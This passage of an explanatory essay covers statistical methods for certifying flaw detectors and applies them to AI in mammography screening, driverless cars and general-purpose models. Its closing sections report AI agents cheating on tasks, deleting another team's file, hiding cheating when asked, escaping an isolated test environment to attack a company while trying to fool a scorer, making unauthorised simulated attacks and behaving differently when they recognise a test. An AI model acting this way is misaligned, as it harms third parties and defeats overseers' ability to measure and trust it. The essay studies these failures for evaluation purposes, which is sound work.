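A fitted POD curve can give a very low miss rate from a small trial, but this doesn't show that the detector achieves that rate. In the invented trial of 60 flaws used earlier, the curve gives a POD of 99% at 6 mm. Extended to 10 mm, it implies that the detector misses one flaw in about 56,000. The trial contained no flaw larger than 6 mm, so the 10 mm figure comes entirely from the shape of the logistic curve, which must approach 100% as flaw size increases.

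Real detection rates may level off or even fall as cracks get deeper. A crack that starts at the inner surface of a pipe normally returns one echo from the corner where it meets the surface and another from its tip. Meyer and Holmes describe cases where inspectors see only the tip echo of a deep crack and mistake it for a manufacturing defect. They note that the probability of detection might then stop rising with depth, which a logistic curve cannot represent.

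An analyst can allow for levelling off by adding a ceiling, c:

POD(a) = c / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1·ln a))

If the ceiling c is 0.98, the detector misses 2% of even the largest flaws. Under the ordinary model, which has no ceiling, a miss on a very large flaw flattens the whole curve. With a ceiling, the same miss can lower c and leave the steep part almost unchanged.

Only large flaws can reveal the ceiling, and a trial needs many of them. A detector with a ceiling of 98% has a 55% chance of finding all the flaws in a set of 30 large ones. Ruling out a ceiling of 98% or lower with 95% confidence takes 149 large flaws, all found, and ruling out 99% takes 299. The need for so many large flaws conflicts with the usual advice to concentrate flaws where the curve is rising. A developer who follows that advice can measure a90 well and still have almost no evidence about the flaws most likely to break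 the structure. In the invented trial, the ten hits on 6 mm flaws, taken alone, are compatible with a POD as low as 74%.

The ceiling model still assumes that POD never falls as flaws grow. Testing that assumption requires counting misses separately in each size range, and showing 99% POD in three ranges would take 897 flaws.

### Reporting the POD for unfavourable flaws

An average can also hide poor results among flaws of the same size. Koh and Meeker (2019), in *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data*, treat POD as varying with the crack and the inspector, and estimate how low it might be in an unfavourable case. The 5% quantile of POD at a given size is the value that 95% of crack-and-inspector pairs exceed.

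The simulated X-ray study by Xia and colleagues shows how far the two measures can differ. They publish average POD and suggest quantile POD as an extension, which can be calculated from their median estimates. Cracks about 53 microns deep have an average POD of 90% but a 5% quantile of about 0.5%, so in the least favourable 5% of crack-and-reader pairs, the reader almost never finds the crack. In most pairs the reader nearly always finds it, but in about one in ten the reader usually misses it. The 5% quantile reaches 90% only at a depth of about 61 microns, and the 1% quantile at about 72.

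Meyer and Holmes consider a low quantile more suitable than the average when the probability of detection (POD) will feed into a safety analysis, because several teams will perform worse than the average. Calculating a low quantile for a frozen model requires fresh scans of each flaw. If the result were the same for every scan of a given flaw, each flaw's own POD would be either 0 or 100%, and the 5% quantile would jump from 0 to 100% at the size where the average passes 95%.

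Quantile POD does not reduce the number of flaws a trial needs. Xia and colleagues assume that detection difficulty follows a bell-shaped distribution across cracks. The 1% quantile depends heavily on that assumption, because only about one of their 105 cracks would lie in that tail. A rare type of crack that no reader could see might be missing from the sample.

### Why testing alone runs out

Software engineers faced an extreme version of this problem in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still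 expect to wait 114 years.

Repairing the software after each failure does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults become rarer and harder to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing five faults cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains a detector after every miss faces the same difficulty. Retraining is also riskier than an ordinary repair, since it can make the detector miss flaws it used to find.

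Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. Detectors appear to meet both conditions, but the supply of known flaws limits their testing far more than computing time does. At a minute per tube, a detector could read data from 2,995 flawed reactor tubes in about 50 hours. Testers must also know the correct answer for every input, so they would need 2,995 flaws of known size and position.

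A second well-known argument from 1993, by Littlewood and Strigini, uses Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. A tester with no idea of a detector's miss rate might start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the detector then finds n flaws in a row, the chance that it will find the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is 50.1% for 299 flaws. A long run without a miss therefore supports confidence about a shorter future run, but gives only about even odds of another run as long.

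Both arguments concern testing alone, so neither rules out a claim that also relies on what engineers know about how the system works. Inspection targets of 99% or 99.9% are also much less demanding than one failure in a billion.

### Adding other evidence cautiously

Conservative Bayesian inference combines prior evidence with test results without assuming more than is known. In the version set out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the expert makes only one statement before the test, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 1%". Many different beliefs fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate of the miss rate after the test.

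Let y be the claimed miss rate, x the expert's doubt about the claim, and n the number of flaws tested, all of them found. The worst belief puts probability 1 − x on a miss rate of exactly y, and probability x on some higher rate z. The chance of missing the next flaw is then at most

[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n · y + x(1 − z)^n · z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. A very high z would hurt most before the test, but a run of hits nearly rules it out. The most damaging z is therefore only moderately higher than y.

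Take y = 1%, x = 10% and 60 flaws, all found. The worst z is about 2.7%. The term (1 − x)(1 − y)^n is 0.9 × 0.99^60, or 0.492, and the term x(1 − z)^n is 0.1 × 0.973^60, or 0.019. The bound is

(0.492 × 0.01 + 0.019 × 0.027) / (0.492 + 0.019) = 1.06%

Before the test, the same belief supported a bound no better than 10.9%, because the 10% doubt included the possibility that the detector missed every defect. Bishop and colleagues' example shows a similar improvement. An expert who is 99% sure of a failure rate of 0.05% can claim a bound of about 1% before testing and 0.057% after 50 successes.

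The 1.06% figure is an upper bound on the probability of missing the next flaw. Unlike a confidence bound, it depends on the expert's opinion. If the expert had been only 50% sure of the 1% claim, the figure would be about 1.5%. Sixty hits alone show, with 95% confidence, a POD of at least about 95%.

The expert's opinion is also the method's weak point. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well mainly where they make frequent predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters do. An expert on detectors may never learn which flaws a detector missed. However many flaws the detector finds, this version of the method can never support a miss rate below y, so if the expert claims 1%, testing cannot support a claim of 0.1%.

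Strigini and Povyakalo remove that limit by starting from the chance that the software has no faults. If that chance is 50%, a run of successes gives at least an 80% chance of another run of the same length, compared with about 50% for the tester who started with no idea. Programmers can sometimes justify such a belief about simple software whose logic they have proved correct. For a detector, having no faults would mean never missing a flaw within its scope, which is hard to believe of a neural network trained on limited examples.

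Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to tests with some failures, but warn that small departures from independence between tests can change the result significantly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. Their approach is safer for flaws that share specimens.

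### Aiming tests at likely misses

A random sample of flaws contains mostly common types. In a stratified sample, the tester divides flaws into types and decides how many of each to include, then weights the results by how often each type occurs in service. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* addresses the general problem of tests whose mix of cases differs from the mix in use.

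Suppose 5% of service flaws are of a rare type, and a detector finds all 300 flaws in a test. The table gives the highest miss rates that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence.

| Test flaws | Rare type only | All flaws, if 5% are rare | All flaws, if 20% are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: 285 common, 15 rare | 18% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Stratified sample: 200 common, 100 rare | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

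Stratifying weakens the overall claim slightly if the 5% estimate is right, but it protects the owner if the rare type proves more common. It also gives a much tighter bound on the miss rate for the rare type, which matters if those flaws are the dangerous ones. Each bound holds only if the flaws tested are a fair sample of their type, and the bounds don't cover types that nobody thought to include.

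Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual flaws, usually in a simulator. The tester draws difficult flaws more often than they occur in service, then gives each miss a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ p(flaw)/q(flaw), summed over the misses

Suppose one crack in a thousand is tight and tilted, and the detector misses a tenth of those cracks but no others. Its true miss rate is one in 10,000, so a test on 1,000 random cracks would probably produce no misses. If the tester makes half the 1,000 cracks tight and tilted, the detector will miss about 50. Each miss is weighted by p/q, where p is how often that kind of crack occurs in service and q is how often the tester draws it. The weight here is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is again one in 10,000.

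The calculation gives a valid estimate for the simulated population and needs far fewer runs, but it cannot show that tight, tilted cracks really make up one in a thousand. If they make up one in a hundred, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate. The tester also has to know roughly where the misses lie, because a detector with a second weakness in a region the tester hardly samples may appear much better than it is.

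A worst-case search looks for defects that the detector misses, without estimating how often they occur. Software varies a simulated crack's angle, depth and position, and keeps the changes that lower the detector's score until the detector misses the crack. The tester can direct the search at the largest flaw that could escape detection. If the search produces a missed crack 12 mm deep, that proves the detector can miss a crack of that size in the simulator, and scanning a real crack of the same shape would show whether the detector misses that too. If the search finds no missed crack deeper than 5 mm, that suggests the detector is robust, but a better search might still find one. Finding none is proof only if the search covers every possible case or if physics shows that the untested cases must be easier to detect.

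### Setting the threshold from a sample of flaws

Conformal risk control starts from the miss rate that the owner will accept and uses a sample of flaws to set the decision threshold. The developer runs the frozen model on n flaws that it has not trained on, called the calibration set, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(misses in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable miss rate. The added 1 treats the next flaw as if the detector had already missed it. For α = 1%, a set of 99 flaws allows no misses, and a set of 999 allows nine. The method does not require a particular POD curve or a well-behaved distribution of scores, which suits detectors whose scores bunch near 0 and 1.

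The guarantee limits the chance of missing the next flaw to 1% only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 flaws, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, which varies by chance. The detector's true miss rate would exceed 1% for about 37% of such sets and 3% for about 5%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular detector misses no more than 1% of flaws still needs 299 flaws without a miss.

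The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, under which the next field flaw's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration flaws' scores. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Calibrating on flaws from service records can also break it, because the records omit flaws that inspectors missed, and those might score much lower.

The method does not limit false calls either. If one calibration flaw looks just like sound metal, a threshold low enough to catch it will flag most of the structure. The owner would then know that the detector cannot usefully meet the target, which is better than finding out after a failure.

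### Three routes to approval

A regulator could require a statistical threshold, such as 299 hits out of 299. The best argument for this is that the developer's reputation and persuasiveness don't affect the result. Anyone who knows the number of flaws and misses can check the claim, and two detectors that take the same test are directly comparable. The weakness is that an affordable test can miss a complete blind spot. A detector that finds every flaw except one type, which makes up 1% of the total, will pass the 29-flaw test about 75% of the time. It would pass even a test of 299 randomly sampled flaws 5% of the time, and it would always pass a test whose specimens didn't include that type.

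A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ENIQ's technical justification is similar. A safety case can include the physics of the inspection, the training data, stratified trials and searches for worst cases, so it can address a blind spot that a random sample would probably miss. It can also take other safeguards into account, which can reduce the reliability that the system itself must demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues describe an example involving the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor. The original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler, separate hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Regulators accepted the revised figure,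 and later tests supported it.

Sizewell also illustrates the case against this route. Bishop and colleagues say it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. Strigini and Povyakalo add that turning a list of good development practices into a failure rate has no scientific basis. Extensive records of how carefully a developer trained a detector may therefore reassure a regulator without showing how many flaws the detector misses. A safety case deserves more trust when it states a miss rate and shows how much of the claim comes from tests and how much from judgement.

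The third route is to introduce the detector in stages while a person or a second method can still catch its misses. Analysts might first read all the data without the detector's marks, then all of it with them, and only later rely on the detector to screen it. Lindgren favours keeping a human inspector permanently to check data quality and judge unusual signals that a statistical model might not flag. In a POD study, the US Air Force tested software that assists its inspectors, and it put the software into use in 2004. This route gives the owner experience with real structures, and a weakness in the detector does not have to lead to a missed defect.

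That protection depends on the backup finding what the detector misses. Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* that developers often train computer vision models on public image collections whose overlap is hard to establish. Two models from different developers may therefore fail together. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo base their calculation for paired systems on how sure an assessor is that both systems fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. As a simple illustration, suppose two methods each miss 5% of flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25%. An assessor who is only 90% sure of independence, and allows for complete overlap otherwise, gets 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.7%.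 Most of that figure comes from doubt about independence, so better evidence about shared misses would help more than a small improvement in either method.

Staged use can also take a long time to produce that evidence. A detector must find 59 independent flaws without a miss to show that it finds at least 95% of the flaws that a backup finds. A group of plants that together found five flaws a year would need about 12 years, and the detector could not be changed during that time.

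## What this implies for certifying AI in medicine, transport and general-purpose models

Engineers who qualify inspection systems use several practices that could apply to other kinds of AI. They plot performance against a measure of difficulty, usually flaw size, and report a confidence bound instead of an average score. They test on hidden cases with known answers, freeze the version under test and have an outsider judge the result. They also try to count the missed defects later, although infrastructure owners rarely manage this. The table shows how far each practice has spread.

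| Practice | Breast screening | Driverless cars | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Breast density, type of tumour | Road type, severity of crash | Length of task for ability, none agreed for harm |
| Confidence bound | Published with the main trial | Useful for injuries, too wide for deaths | Sometimes published, often wide |
| Hidden test with known answers | Old mammograms from women whose later health is known | Simulated and staged situations | Private test items, which a model may recognise as a test |
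| Frozen version | One version per trial | Updates during the miles counted | New versions every few months |
| Independent examiner | Medical regulators | Regulators receive crash reports | Assessors whom the company invites |
| Follow-up of misses | Records of later cancers | Police and insurance records | No comprehensive record |

### Breast screening

The strongest example is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so less depended on this AI than on the detector at Ringhals.

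Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer received a false call. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The trial could count misses because an undetected tumour often grows until it causes symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They can diagnose it whatever her mammogram showed, so the follow-up includes women whom the screening cleared. Pipeline operators, by contrast, seldom dig up pipe that a tool has cleared.

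The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the standard group's 1.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI passed because the whole interval is below the trial's preset limit of a 20% increase, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

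The rise in the detection rate also needs careful reading. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 420 | 80.5% |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 355 | 73.8% |

Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, and chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as 420 to 355. Some of the extra cancers found with AI probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women and led to unnecessary treatment for others. Even this unusually good follow-up does not count missed cancers that cause no symptoms. The standard group probably had similar cancers that went undetected, so its true detection rate was probably below 73.8%.

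It also includes cancers that nobody could have seen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later developed interval cancers. They found signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. Those 82 tumours may have been invisible, or may not have existed yet. Pipeline investigators faced the same uncertainty about the Keystone crack.

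Gommers and colleagues compare results across several measures of difficulty. AI raised the detection rate at all ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Plotting detection against tumour size, as is done for cracks, would be harder because doctors measure an interval cancer when they diagnose it, up to two years after the mammogram that missed it.

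### Updating an approved medical model

The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old.

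The update therefore improved performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but showed no sign of improving it on those they missed. A developer who tested only on the first kind would have reported a clear gain. The test on photographs of steel bridges had the same weakness.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. The agency's guidance for AI, finalized two years later, calls for a "predetermined change control plan" in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the data and pass marks it will use to test them, and the risks they might create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release an update that passes those tests.

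This is more flexible than ENIQ's rule on technical changes, but small losses could add up over successive updates. A plan would guard against that by comparing every update with the version the FDA first approved, on fresh cases that include interval cancers.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

For a driverless car, the event to count is a crash, and the size of the test is the distance driven. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's rate is λ deaths per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−λm). Setting that chance to 5% at the human rate gives

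m = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) = 275 million miles

This is the equivalent of the 29-of-29 test, and passing it shows only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. If a fleet is truly 20% safer, demonstrating that takes more than ten billion miles, because the two rates are so close. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

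The estimate of billions of miles assumes a small improvement and counts only deaths. A fleet that is 80% safer would have about an 87% chance of showing within 580 million miles that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, in a test that allows up to two deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so counting them provides evidence sooner.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has such evidence. Its researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025 and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99% fewer, and even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

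Waymo's data could support a claim about serious injuries, but a claim about deaths would need more miles or other evidence. Waymo had recorded 127 million miles by September 2025. Even if nobody had died, the data would have shown only that the fleet's death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the rate for human drivers.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Children cross the road in front of those buses, but the fault would not have appeared in crash statistics until a car hit a child. Testers can look for such faults by staging each dangerous situation often enough to measure it separately, much as they would use a stratified sample of flaws to test an inspection system.

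Waymo also updated its software while accumulating the miles it counted, so the crash rate describes a series of versions. If the count restarted after each update, no version would drive far enough to establish its own rate. Developers can instead run a new version through recorded situations and examine where its decisions differ from the old version's, as an infrastructure owner can with archived ultrasonic data. The comparison is weaker for cars because a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new decisions.

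### Estimating rare outputs from language models

General-purpose models handle far more cases than any inspection system. If testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen requests and none produces a harmful answer, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests would produce one. Across a billion requests, that still allows up to about a million harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test how a model will behave across far more requests. For each request, they estimate the chance that the model would give a harmful answer, even if none appears in the test. They can sometimes calculate this chance directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. They then look at how the highest of these chances rises as the number of requests grows, and extend the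 trend to larger numbers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests has a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. In the method, each tenfold increase in requests divides the exponent by the same factor, here 1.5 (from 9 to 6).

| Requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst request |
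|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.8 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. These forecasts are still extrapolations, like estimating the probability of detecting a 10 mm flaw from a trial that only included flaws up to 6 mm. They also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones.

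In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling worked better than random sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal values. They used small models and precisely defined sets of inputs, and nobody can define the inputs of a public chatbot that precisely.

For tests of a model's ability, as opposed to harm, the time a skilled person needs for a task can measure difficulty much as flaw size does in inspection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate against this time. It usually reports the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An employer who needs reliable work would want the much shorter length at which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, with a confidence bound.

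### A current set of failure rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

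Gray Swan follows several of the inspection engineers' practices. It keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and it tests named versions. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal gives a confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is 4.1% with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models is uncertain.

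The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. An average of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or that it always cheats in one and never in the rest. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check which. Repeats add little information if a model tends to do the same thing each time, just as testing an inspection system on copies of one crack adds little. If a model never cheated in 25 independent scenarios, a buyer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of similar scenarios.

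### Outside assessors at AI companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is using it internally, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Nuclear regulators follow similar reasoning when they qualify the equipment, procedure and people as well as the software.

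In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how that condition can limit what readers are able to check. The report examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement,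 as they do with the Ringhals qualification.

OpenAI named four assessors in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. The team has the right to describe the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Of these projects, the Transluce review is the closest to what a qualification body does, because it checks whether a test would catch the failures it is meant to catch.

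NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. ENIQ's independent qualification body has a specification of the failures a system must avoid and how reliably it must avoid them. OpenAI's assessors would lack such a specification even with full access. Without one, they could report problems but could not determine whether the company had passed.

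### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a crack, a general-purpose model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Freezing the model does not prevent this, because the signs of a test are part of its input. Suppose a model produces harmful answers to 1% of requests in ordinary use but to none when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

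Models can also exploit the tests themselves, which the physical specimens used in inspection trials cannot do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

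Simulation avoids the physical danger of such tests. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute gave it a fully simulated cybersecurity task. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. If the model realised nothing was real, it might have attacked more freely than it would in practice, so recognising a test could make a model look either better or worse.

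Another difference is that some users look for failures. Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards in its public competitions, of which 2.8% succeeded. In its November 2026 competition, the hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so an average rate gives little idea of what a skilled and persistent attacker could do.

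Open-ended tasks also lack a full list of flaw types, and testers may disagree about what counts as a failure. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games without saying so. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. With only five games, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but that is well below the rate in the first 20. A crack's length does not depend on how the inspection procedure is worded, but whether the model cheated in the first 20 games depends on what "your ability" meant.

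### Why the engineering approach may still help

Its supporters can reply that many of these problems come from claiming too much. ENIQ's standard requires the expected flaws to be specified, so no test could certify a general-purpose model as "safe" under it, but a test could support a claim about one use with defined tasks and failures. The Stanford institute HAI recommends asking exactly what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they tested and explain how they checked for cheating and other effects that could invalidate the result.

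Testers can also measure how much a model's behavior changes when it is tested. They can run the same task with and without signs of a test, and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Any difference in the results is itself a finding. Assessors inside a company can look at how training rewarded the model, which a test of its outputs would not reveal. Such evidence could serve the same purpose as the technical justification in a European qualification.

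Repeatable tests provide a check on that kind of judgement. If another laboratory can run the same test on the same frozen version, a company's claim no longer depends on which assessor it invited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

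The replies are most convincing when a test finds failures. A model that cheats in 62.8% of private scenarios has a serious problem even if it recognised some of them as tests. A rate of 0.8% is harder to interpret, because the model may be honest, may have recognised the tests or may cheat in ways that the 25 scenarios do not cover. A developer who wants to rely on the low rate would need evidence against the last two explanations, and the most direct source is records of the model's real work.
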